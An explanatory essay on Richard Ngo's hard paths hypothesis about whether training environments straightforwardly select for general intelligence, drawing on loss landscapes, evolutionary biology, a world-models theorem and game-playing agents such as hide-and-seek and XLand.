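# The hard paths hypothesis: can environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence?

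## What does it mean for an environment to select for intelligence?

The hard paths hypothesis, stated by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2020, holds that environments that straightforwardly reward the development of general intelligence are rare, so most learning systems will settle into narrow skills. If he is right, faster computers and better learning methods may not be enough to produce a machine with the breadth of a human mind, because someone would also have to find or build an environment that rewards breadth. The hypothesis draws on machine learning and evolutionary biology, which both study processes that produce competent behaviour nobody specified in advance.

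### Model, training method, environment

A model, a training method and an environment together shape a trained AI system. In present systems, the model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The training method is the rule for changing those numbers. The environment is everything outside the learner that determines what it experiences and what score its behaviour earns. Examples include a game, a body of text, a set of graded exercises and, for an animal, a habitat.

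The meaning of "environment" varies a little. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training language models, uses the word for the tasks and the harness (the software through which the model works on a task), but not for the trainer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights towards higher scores). *The Second Half*, an essay on the same kind of training, divides the subject into algorithm, environment and priors (what the system already has before this training starts). It adds that researchers long focused mostly on the algorithm.

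The environment deserves a closer look because it determines which behaviour scores well. The same network, trained with the same method, will learn to tell birds apart if it is given recordings of birdsong labelled by species, or to translate if it is given pairs of French and English sentences. Neither the network nor the method contained anything about birds or French. The model limits which behaviours are possible, and the method affects how well the search for them goes.

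### Loss and its landscape

Training requires a number to optimize, usually the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing.

A commuter who wants to spend less time in her car faces the same kind of problem with a single setting, the time at which she leaves home. Her loss is the length of the drive. Suppose that leaving at 8:30 costs her 50 minutes and leaving at 8:20 costs her 46. Around that time, each minute earlier saves 0.4 of a minute. Gradient descent is the rule of moving in whichever direction lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the steepness:

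new setting = old setting − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 25, a slope of 0.4 moves her departure ten minutes earlier. The steps shrink as the savings shrink, and she settles on leaving at 8:00, when the drive takes 40 minutes. If she tries 7:50, the drive takes 43 minutes because a factory changes shifts at 7:30 and the roads are filling up, so she stays at 8:00. If she had left at 6:45, ahead of the factory traffic, the drive would have taken 25 minutes.

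Her 8:00 departure is a local minimum because no small change shortens the drive, although leaving at 6:45 would. A graph of drive length against departure time is a loss landscape, with a shallow dip at 8:00, a ridge around 7:30 and a deep valley at 6:45. A neural network's landscape has a separate direction for every parameter, so its slope has one component per parameter, but the rule for moving through it is the same. In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random sample of the data, much as the commuter might judge a departure time from one morning's traffic. Each step therefore takes little compute but is somewhat erratic, which occasionally carries the learner over a low ridge.

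If the factory closes, the ridge disappears, and the same woman following the same rule moves from 8:30 all the way to 6:45. The closure changed neither her nor the best departure time, but it allowed a series of small improvements to lead there.

Developers train language models in two ways, and both fit this description. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the fragment that followed. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This second search is for high reward instead of low loss, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.

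### Natural selection as a second search

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level general intelligence, so it often comes up in arguments about the hypothesis. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, evolution requires replication, variation and differential fitness. Genomes vary because copying is imperfect, and fitness is reproductive success. Improvements accumulate because offspring inherit the genomes of the parents that did well, and new variation builds on those genomes.

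No part of this process involves calculating a slope, and yet the population moves as if something had. Suppose half the members of a population have a trait at value 1 and half at value 2, and that the first kind leave 0.9 descendants each on average and the second kind 1.1. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the next generation is 45% the first kind and 55% the second, and the average of the trait has risen from 1.5 to 1.55. That rise of 0.05 is the variance of the trait (0.25) multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait (0.2). Biologists write the general case as the Price equation:

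Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is the trait, w is relative fitness and Δθ̄ is the change in the trait's population average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second covers any difference between parents and offspring.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and derives a formula that covers both natural selection and gradient descent. In both, change is a force (the slope of performance) multiplied by a metric that rescales the step, plus a bias term and noise. In evolution, the metric is the population's variation. When a population is clustered tightly around its average, the slopes measured across its members become ordinary gradients at a single point. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) also connects the two processes. It describes as "literally gradient ascent" an equation that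 Russell Lande published in the 1970s, and it reports a class of evolutionary algorithms that becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in the limit.

Frank is explicit that his law is a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis. It justifies using the same vocabulary for both processes, so that a local minimum of loss corresponds to a local peak of fitness. But it gives no information about how rugged any actual landscape is, so we have to look at particular environments to find out.

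### Changing only the rewards

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes experiments that evolved short computer programs under different reward schemes. The programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for processing time. Their ancestor was 50 instructions long and could only replicate. Programs that performed any of nine logical operations on strings of bits received extra processing time, and so left more descendants. The hardest operation, EQU, marks every position at which two strings agree, and requires at least five coordinated uses of the only logic instruction available. Performing EQU multiplied a program's processing time by 32, compared with 2 for the easiest operations.

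When the researchers rewarded all nine operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, even though those populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The reward for EQU was just as large and programs that could perform it were just as possible, but nothing preserved the simpler operations from which EQU could be assembled. No single simpler operation was necessary, since 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU when the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two at a time.

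The route to EQU was also less smooth than the commuter's. In the population that the researchers followed most closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU destroyed a simpler operation, which cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Only two individuals ever carried the damaged genotype, while the rest of the population went on as before. A population can have a few members with low fitness while it keeps searching, which is harder for a search that has only one current position.

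EQU is a fixed operation on 32 bits, and nobody would call it intelligence. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function built from useful simpler ones, and replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer to their question of whether complex features can evolve. It leaves open how often an environment that nobody has arranged will reward simpler functions that lead to a complex one, and whether general intelligence can evolve through such steps.

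### What evolution scores

Evolution and neural network training differ in ways that matter for any argument that draws conclusions about one from the other. Gradient descent can compute a separate correction for every parameter after each small batch of examples. Evolution acts on one result per lifetime, the number of surviving offspring, which combines the effects of traits as different as a clever foraging trick and a weak immune system.

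Evolution also changes genomes, whereas training changes the weights that directly produce behaviour. A genome builds a brain, which then learns, and most of what it learns is lost when the animal dies unless others have picked it up. This makes the analogy between evolution and training awkward. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview by Filan, Ngo asked whether gradient descent is like evolution or like learning within a human brain, and answered that it is a bit of both.

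Finally, natural selection favors intelligence only when it helps animals reproduce. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size. After two generations, the large-brained females were better at learning to associate a particular number of symbols with food, but they also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Healy and Rowe suspected that the small-brained fish had eaten less during training and so had less chance to learn, but the fish got all their food in the training and test sessions, and every fish ate daily. Larger brains evolved in the laboratory because the researchers chose the parents, whereas in a stream the benefits of a larger brain would have had to make up for the lost offspring.

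Some environments may not select for intelligence. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, taught pheasant chicks that a certain place or colour marked a hidden mealworm, then switched the rule, and later released the birds into the wild. Among the 154 birds analysed, those that were slow to adjust to the switch were more likely to be alive at four months. Slow adjusters had also been less exploratory as chicks, so the flexible birds may have encountered foxes more often. This is a correlation in one species, and most comparable studies find that better performance goes with higher fitness, but it does show that flexibility can be a disadvantage in some places.

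According to *Nematode mind*, a review of learning and memory in worms, selection favours learning when conditions vary within a single generation but remain reasonably predictable. If conditions never change, a fixed instinct does the same job with fewer resources, and if they change chaotically, what an animal learns soon becomes useless. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* notes that most animals learn only moderately well and lists three possible explanations: there is little selection for learning, there is little heritable variation in it, or its disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

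An environment can select for better brains without selecting for general intelligence. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* notes that selection often acts on particular brain regions, depending on the demands of the local habitat.

### General and narrow

General intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks, including ones very unlike those on which training or selection took place. Humans are the standard example. People learn algebra, fly aircraft and draft contracts, none of which existed in the world that shaped their ancestors' brains. A chess program that defeats every human champion but cannot play draughts has a narrow skill, limited to the task on which it was acquired.

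This is not a precise definition, and there may not be one yet. Ngo told Filan that the concept still refers to something researchers do not understand in mechanical detail. He described it in three ways: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months instead of minutes. He thinks these belong together because memorised rules of thumb can be enough in a narrow domain, but not when the domain is wide, the examples are few or the task is long. A system then needs some way to get more out of limited experience.

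All three come in degrees, and a system can be strong on one and weak on another, so generality is not all-or-nothing. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* describes AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two programs from 2023 that ran the language model GPT-4 in a loop to carry out long projects. GPT-4 could usually draw up a sensible list of tasks and sometimes completed a few of them. Then it would make a small mistake, fail to correct it and become steadily more confused. It had considerable breadth but very little stamina. Developers began to build systems that coped better with many-step work in the second half of 2024.

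The environment determines which traits are selected for, whether it is a stream with guppies, a field with foxes in it or a computer running nine logic puzzles. Some environments must select for general intelligence, since people exist, but how many do?

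## What exactly does the hypothesis claim?

An environment can fail to select for general intelligence in two ways. A general system may score no higher than a narrow one, or it may score much higher but training may have no route to it. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, separates these two cases (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth described above). He supposes a model that would be generally intelligent if its parameters had the right values, then asks how much the general versions of the model outperform the others in the environment, and how straightforward the path to one of them is.

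In terms of the loss landscape, the first question is how low the loss of general solutions is compared with that of other solutions. The second is what the landscape is like between the start of training and those general solutions, including whether the local slopes usually point toward them and how deep the local minima are.

The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general systems dramatically outperform narrow ones and training can reach those general systems through small improvements. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among those that combine many separate tasks. On this view, an environment would need particular features to keep most models from getting stuck. Ngo mentions some candidates, such as agents that keep setting one another harder problems, realistic simulations and certain kinds of human feedback. He treats the two hypotheses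 as ends of a spectrum and says only that the hard end is plausible.

### Four kinds of environment

| | Favourable path | Unfavourable path |
|---|---|---|
| **General systems far ahead** | Training tends to produce general intelligence | Training tends to stop at a narrow skill, although a general system would score much better |
| **General systems level or behind** | General intelligence is within reach, but the score provides little or no push towards it | Training produces a narrow skill, and so would a perfect search |

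Only the top-left cell is an easy path in Ngo's sense. Chess belongs in the bottom row, because being able to draft contracts as well would not help a chess program win more games. An unchanging habitat also belongs there, because a fixed instinct works as well as learning.

The top right case is easy to overlook. The hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best solution in almost every environment. Even if a general system would perform a task best, enough training on that task will eventually produce one only if training can follow a path to it.

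The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. If narrow systems score as well as general ones, the environment's rewards have to change. But if the path to general intelligence is blocked, raising the reward for the final result may not help, and the environment needs to reward intermediate steps.

The answer to the first question can depend on the size of the model. Ngo points out that large neural networks can memorise a lot of information, even when the feedback they receive is random. Suppose an environment consists of 10,000 exam questions and a network is large enough to memorise every answer. It can then get a perfect score however difficult the questions are, so a network that understands the subject cannot score higher. The network that understands the subject would do better on new questions, but the training loss does not include any.

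Ngo thinks this problem is very general, because the loss always measures performance on some specific task. Developers therefore have no principled way to reward a model for succeeding in a manner that will carry over to very different tasks. They can add more tasks, but they will never cover anything near the full range that a general system should handle. So general intelligence has to arise as a by-product of doing well on the tasks used in training.

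### A toy landscape

An example with invented numbers shows how the two questions can have different answers. A model has one adjustable setting, a whole number from 0 to 8. Training starts at 0 and moves to a neighbouring value whenever that lowers the loss. Setting 3 is a narrow solution and setting 8 is a general one. The table gives the loss on task A alone and the total loss when the developers add either task B or task C.

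| Setting | A | B | A + B | C | A + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 (narrow) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 5 (ridge) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
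| 8 (general) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

On task A alone, the loss falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.10, and training stops at the narrow solution because the next setting has a higher loss, 0.18. The general solution has a loss of only 0.02, but training for longer doesn't reach it because the loss would first have to rise to 0.25.

Adding task B removes the ridge. Between settings 3 and 5, the loss on A rises by 0.15 but the loss on B falls by 0.30, so the total keeps falling. The model passes through the narrow solution and continues to the general one.

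Adding task C does not help, even though the narrow solution does just as badly on C as on B, and the general solution just as well. Adding either task increases the general solution's advantage from 0.08 to 0.64. But C gives no credit for partial progress, so the model still gets stuck at setting 3, behind a ridge of the same height as before. It is therefore not enough to add a task that narrow systems do badly on. Performance on the new task also has to improve over the settings where performance on the old task gets worse. Lenski and colleagues found much the same with digital organisms, which evolved EQU only where simpler operations also earned rewards.

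A real network has billions of settings, so training may find a way around a ridge that would block it completely if it could only move along a line. But the extra directions also let training miss the general solution without meeting any ridge. If the route to a narrow skill is steeper at the start, training will mostly follow that route, and once the narrow skill has removed most of the error, there may be hardly any slope left in the other directions.

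### What Ngo assumes about the learner

A search that tried all nine settings would find the general solution. Ngo says the hilliness of the landscape would not matter to a perfect optimiser (an optimiser is the procedure that looks for better settings). But exhaustive search is infeasible for neural networks, because even 100 parameters with nine possible values each would give about 10^95 combinations. Ngo therefore assumes optimisers fairly similar to today's stochastic gradient descent.

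This makes the hypothesis a claim about environments and learners together. A much better optimiser could turn a hard-path environment into an easy one without any change to the environment. Even a little randomness can matter. In the toy landscape, a chance jump from setting 3 to setting 6 would raise the loss on task A from 0.10 to 0.16, but from there the loss falls at every step to the general solution.

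His second assumption is that future models and training methods will not have very strong inductive biases, meaning preferences for some solutions over others before the model sees any data. On this assumption, developers will build powerful learners, and the environment will mostly determine what they learn. Ngo makes a partial exception for regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. He expected it to help a great deal, but did not think anyone understood how far it could turn hard paths into easy ones. Regularisation helps a model handle new examples of a familiar task, whereas people can also handle new kinds of task, such as mathematics, that their ancestors did not evolve to do.

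Ngo supports the assumption of weak biases with the "bitter lesson", an argument by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews several decades in which programs with built-in human knowledge did worse than general methods that used more computation. In chess, programs that relied on massive search overtook those based on human understanding of the game, and a search-based program beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge helps in the short term but eventually holds progress back, and that developers should build in only the methods by which a system can make discoveries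 for itself.

If that is right, Ngo's assumption looks reasonable, since nobody will succeed by writing general intelligence into the model by hand. But Sutton's examples concern knowledge of particular domains, such as chess strategy or the shape of the vocal tract. They do not show that two learners without such knowledge will learn the same things from the same data. The successful image-recognition networks he mentions still have some built-in structure, including convolution, which applies the same small detector across the whole image. Sutton also recommends building in better methods of discovery, and a method unusually good at discovering how to reason might count as one.

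His argument could also count against attempts to design an easy path. An ordered series of exercises contains its designers' beliefs about how learning works, just as a hand-built chess program contains its designers' beliefs about chess. If building such beliefs into a model eventually holds back progress, building them into the environment may do the same.

### Does reasoning come from the algorithm or the task?

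In the comments on Ngo's post, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes questioned the second assumption. They were discussing GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which wrote fluent text but arguably could not reason. Byrnes thought that it had the wrong architecture (the design of the network), not the wrong environment. GPT-3 is a transformer, and transformers learn more from the same text than the older designs they replaced. A future design might learn even more, and become generally intelligent from the text used to train GPT-3.

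Ngo answered that what a model learns comes from its environment. GPT-3, for example, had become good at language without a separate transformer for each part of speech.

Byrnes then deliberately exaggerated both positions. In his own view, transformers trained by gradient descent cannot reason, but people will eventually invent an architecture and learning algorithm that suit reasoning, and training it to predict the same text will produce general intelligence. In the view he attributed to Ngo, reasoning is a property of the trained model, so if a transformer trained to predict text cannot reason, that is evidence that predicting text does not require reasoning, and a different learner given the same task would probably not reason either.

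Ngo accepted this as a caricature of his view. So did Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with two reservations. He said that nobody yet knew that transformers trained on text could not reason, and he was unwilling to claim that larger ones would be unable to. He also thought it plausible, though doubtful, that text prediction would be enough with a slightly better architecture and learning algorithm. He did not doubt this in what he called a degenerate case, where people put so much information into the architecture that they had more or less built the general intelligence themselves.

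Ngo and Byrnes disagreed less than the caricatures suggest. Ngo found it entirely plausible that future architectures would be able to reason because they were more powerful in general. He rejected only the idea that someone would develop an architecture biased towards reasoning in particular. Byrnes expected something of that kind. He thought reasoning required a certain sort of algorithm to run while the model was in use, and that trained transformers of any size did not run it, though he described his reasons for believing this as still "a bit of a hazy tangle".

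The effects of algorithm and task can't be fully separated, because a loss landscape belongs to a particular network on a particular task, and changing either can move the ridges. Transformers outperform older designs on the same text, which is good evidence that architecture affects how far training gets. But a better architecture would not necessarily produce general intelligence on every task, because knowing contract law doesn't help a network win at chess, whatever its architecture.

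A clean test would be to train different architectures on the same text, or the same architecture in different environments, and compare how well the resulting models reason. Language models have become far better at reasoning since 2020, which bears out Shah's caution, but developers changed the models' size, design and training tasks all at once, so this progress is not a clean test.

Another commenter doubted that environments were holding anyone back, arguing that no one had failed to master Go for lack of a program that implemented the rules, and that GPT-3's developers had so much text that the model did not get through it even once. Ngo conceded that the case for environments as a bottleneck was much weaker for the present than for the coming decades. But he did not think the existence of unsolved environments showed much, since better ones might still allow faster progress towards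 general intelligence. For example, he suggested annotating GPT-3's training text to mark good reasoning. He also proposed asking whether researchers would know what to do with algorithms ten years ahead of their time and 10,000 times as much computing power. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime.

### What "rare" and "straightforwardly" could mean

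The meaning of "rare" in the hypothesis depends on the set of environments it refers to. If Ngo means all possible environments, the hypothesis is almost certainly true, because most conceivable games have arbitrary rules and scores, and nobody expects playing them to produce general intelligence. But this version hardly matters, because developers do not choose environments at random.

If he means the environments that researchers would think of trying, the hypothesis is much more interesting. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the environments researchers try offers an easy path, and that each attempt is independent. Ten attempts would then have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the proportion is one in a thousand, ten attempts have a 1% chance and a hundred attempts still have less than a 10% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since researchers learn from failures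 and copy one another's mistakes, but the proportion would still greatly affect how long the search takes.

Ngo seems to have this second reading in mind when he warns against overconfidence. Earlier researchers also expected their tasks to require general intelligence, he says, so anyone who claims to have found such tasks now should explain why their position is different. Elsewhere he asks how many animal species would become generally intelligent if they had larger brains without any added drawbacks. That question is about natural habitats, and a low proportion there would not imply a low proportion among designed environments, because no one chose the habitats to produce general intelligence. Ngo acknowledges this, noting that a model that reads gigabytes of text does not have to invent language as humans did. But he thinks other useful features would be harder to supply. Even the best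 video games of the time were far from allowing the flexible handling of objects that makes tools worthwhile, and a model might need thousands or millions of example theories before it learned to do science instead of repeating what it had read.

Easy paths can also be rare without being hard to find, and developers need only one environment that works. If easy paths are extremely rare but one of them is an obvious thing to try, such as predicting internet text, the hypothesis is true but doesn't delay developers.

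"Straightforwardly" is just as loose. No training score can include the tasks left out of training, so the word cannot mean that the environment rewards generality directly. Ngo's phrasing suggests a matter of degree, with slopes usually pointing in the right direction and most models avoiding getting stuck. That leaves open how many models count as "most" and how long they have. Even with rewards for simpler operations, fewer than half of the digital populations evolved EQU. The environment certainly helped, but it is debatable whether it made the path straightforward.

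One way to make "straightforwardly" more precise is to fix a learner and a compute budget, then ask what share of training runs in an environment reach general intelligence. In the same environment, 90% of runs might succeed with one budget and almost none with a thousandth of that budget. Two people could agree on all of those figures and still disagree about the hard paths hypothesis if they had different budgets in mind. For forecasting, the relevant budget is the one developers will be able to afford.

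### What a successful agent must contain

A mathematical result partly answers the first of Ngo's questions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as a good approximation of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to each possible next situation.

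The theorem applies to a simplified world. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see exactly which state it is in, the probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its behaviour then determines an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error no larger than this:

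|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), and an event happens half the time (P = 0.5). The error in the agent's model of that event is at most 0.10 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if the sequences it can handle are long enough.

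The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must go left to bet that it will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. When k is 6, going right is better, with a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, going left is better, with a 62% chance. An observer who sees the best possible agent switch from right to left when k rises from 6 to 7 can infer that the door opens roughly 70% of the time, without seeing anyone push it.

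The result depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. Such an agent does not need a world model.

The theorem's conditions are stricter than they need to be. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the conditions, but the models recovered from the agents' behaviour were still fairly accurate on average. These models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to worlds they can only partly see. *What Capable Agents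 Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that do well on average instead of on every goal.

These results show that some environments strongly favour agents with a world model. If the score depends on a wide range of long goals, an agent can't do well across them all without a world model. These goals can be quite simple, like the bets about the door. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning certain sets of simple tasks may give an agent enough knowledge to generalise, in principle, to any task in that world.

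A world model falls short of general intelligence. The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers only new goals in a familiar world, and Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed world requires strictly more knowledge. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals don't require, which is the exam-question problem again.

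The theorem doesn't address Ngo's second question. It starts with an agent that already succeeds, and holds however that agent came about. In the toy landscape, it shows that everything in the deep valley has a certain property, but not whether there is a ridge in front of the valley.

Richens and colleagues sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from it. They suggest that it could "explain away" theories on which particular pressures, such as a complex social life, drove the evolution of human cognitive abilities, because any animal that had to solve simple navigation tasks without repeated attempts would need a world model. But evolution does not always produce what an animal needs. Animals that failed at such tasks might have died out, or survived by avoiding them, and a complex social life might have made the intermediate steps towards a world model worthwhile. They are more cautious about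 AI, arguing that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder.

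## Why have agents trained in games stayed narrow?

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. DeepMind's later systems were also narrow. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, could not play each other's games.

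Ngo's main argument for the hard paths hypothesis starts from this history:

1. Many researchers expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence.
2. Systems with only narrow skills mastered all three.
3. The systems stayed narrow because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and the score measured only the game.
4. So if a task seems to require general intelligence, that is weak evidence that it does, and a system's success at the task is weak evidence that the system is general.

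Nobody disputes that these systems were narrow. It is harder to establish what researchers expected, because few wrote it down as plainly as Hofstadter did, and Ngo says only that the old view of chess was not far from this.

The argument is a good warning against trusting intuitions about which tasks are hard, but it is weaker evidence that easy paths are rare. Researchers picked games with fixed rules, a clear winner and a simulator fast enough to run millions of matches, all of which help a narrow player. A general system would also have had little advantage over a narrow one in any of these games. So we can learn little from the three games about whether training would produce breadth where breadth would greatly raise the score. To find that out, we need environments in which the same learner has to do many different things.

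### Networks that learned random labels

Whether training strengthens only what the score measures depends on how flexible the learner is. If networks could represent only sensible general rules, even a narrow score might produce them.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this flexibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs, and replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing in a picture predicted its label. Standard image-recognition networks still learned the assigned label of every training picture, but they learned no general rule and did no better than guessing on new pictures.

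The same kinds of networks, trained on the true labels, recognised most new pictures. So a network that could memorise everything does not always do so. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation explained little of this. When they switched off the usual regularisers, one network's accuracy on new pictures fell only from about 89% to about 86%. Most of the generalisation must have come from the data, the network's design and gradient descent itself.

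Stronger regularisation can favour understanding over memorisation, but it also removes any generality that the training tasks don't require. A common form adds a penalty for complexity to the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising the answers to 10,000 exam questions takes 10,000 units of complexity and understanding the subject takes 2,000. Both solutions answer every question, so understanding has the lower loss. But suppose that playing chess takes 1,000 units and drafting contracts takes another 1,000. If the training environment only involves chess, a system that can do both has a higher loss than one that can only play chess.

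A penalty on complexity helps only where one general ability is simpler than all the separate skills it would replace. If each narrow skill takes 50 units of complexity and a general ability that covers every task takes 2,000, the general ability is simpler only when there are more than 40 tasks. Even then, the penalty changes which solution scores best but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The example still suggests that training one agent on a very large number of related tasks could make game-playing agents less narrow.

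According to the hard paths hypothesis, even this usually won't be enough. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built three environments that provide some evidence against this stronger claim.

### Hide-and-seek

An autocurriculum is a sequence of increasingly hard challenges that learners create for one another by competing or cooperating. Ngo thought it was one of the features that might make an easy path. It is attractive because nobody has to write the tasks. When one side finds a winning strategy, the other faces a new problem.

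In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) set up a game of hide-and-seek between teams of one to three agents in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. At each moment, hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for doing so.

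| Team | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Running away and chasing | Early in training |
| Hiders | Building forts out of boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Climbing into forts with ramps | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Locking the ramps far away | About 110 million |
| Seekers | "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking every box before building | Later still |

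The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Surfing was possible because a quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground. If the agent held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too.

It is impressive that such a simple score produced six rounds of strategy, and at first sight the result fits the easy paths hypothesis. To test whether anything the agents had learned carried over to other tasks, Baker and colleagues gave them five new ones in the same world, with the same controls and kinds of object. They trained the agents further on each task and compared them with two others, one that started from scratch and one that had been trained to explore by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states.

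Hide-and-seek experience helped slightly on three of the tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. On a fourth task, keeping count of boxes that had moved behind a wall, agents that had practised exploring did slightly better than the hide-and-seek agents. On the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, agents that had repeatedly built shelters in hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than a network that had never built anything, and ended at the same level.

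The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because before each test the researchers reset the last layer of the network, which turns internal features into actions. The agents therefore lost part of what they knew about moving boxes. Still, a person who had built hundreds of forts would not need to relearn how to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving the world but not their skills, which were too specific to hide-and-seek.

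Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the possible strategies in this world are limited and that training would probably not produce any beyond the six. Fewer strategies appeared when they randomised the layout less. Competition put the challenges in a useful order, but the boxes, ramps and walls determined which challenges were possible.

### XLand

DeepMind's XLand varied the rules of the game as well as the layout. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes a family of three-dimensional worlds in which each player has a goal made up of simple relations. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while looking at an opponent who is not holding it. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives its goal in coded form. Each combination of a landscape, a set of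 goals and a set of other players is a separate task.

The researchers tested the agents on 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 pairs of landscapes and games with seven different co-players. They also wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide-and-seek. Some of these presented situations that the training generator could never produce. They kept both sets out of training.

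Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the researchers tested each task before using it. They kept a task only if the agent rarely scored highly on it, the agent reliably outscored a player acting at random, and the random player scored poorly. They trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations were also rewarded for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged them to interfere with their surroundings.

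In the early generations, agents trained without the task selection or the extra reward learned nothing useful. In a later experiment, removing the task selection alone cut performance by about 65%. Both versions drew on the same generator of worlds and games, so they differed in which tasks the agent met and when. This is good evidence for Ngo's view that the path matters separately from the destination, since training on the same collection of tasks can succeed or fail depending on how the tasks are selected and ordered.

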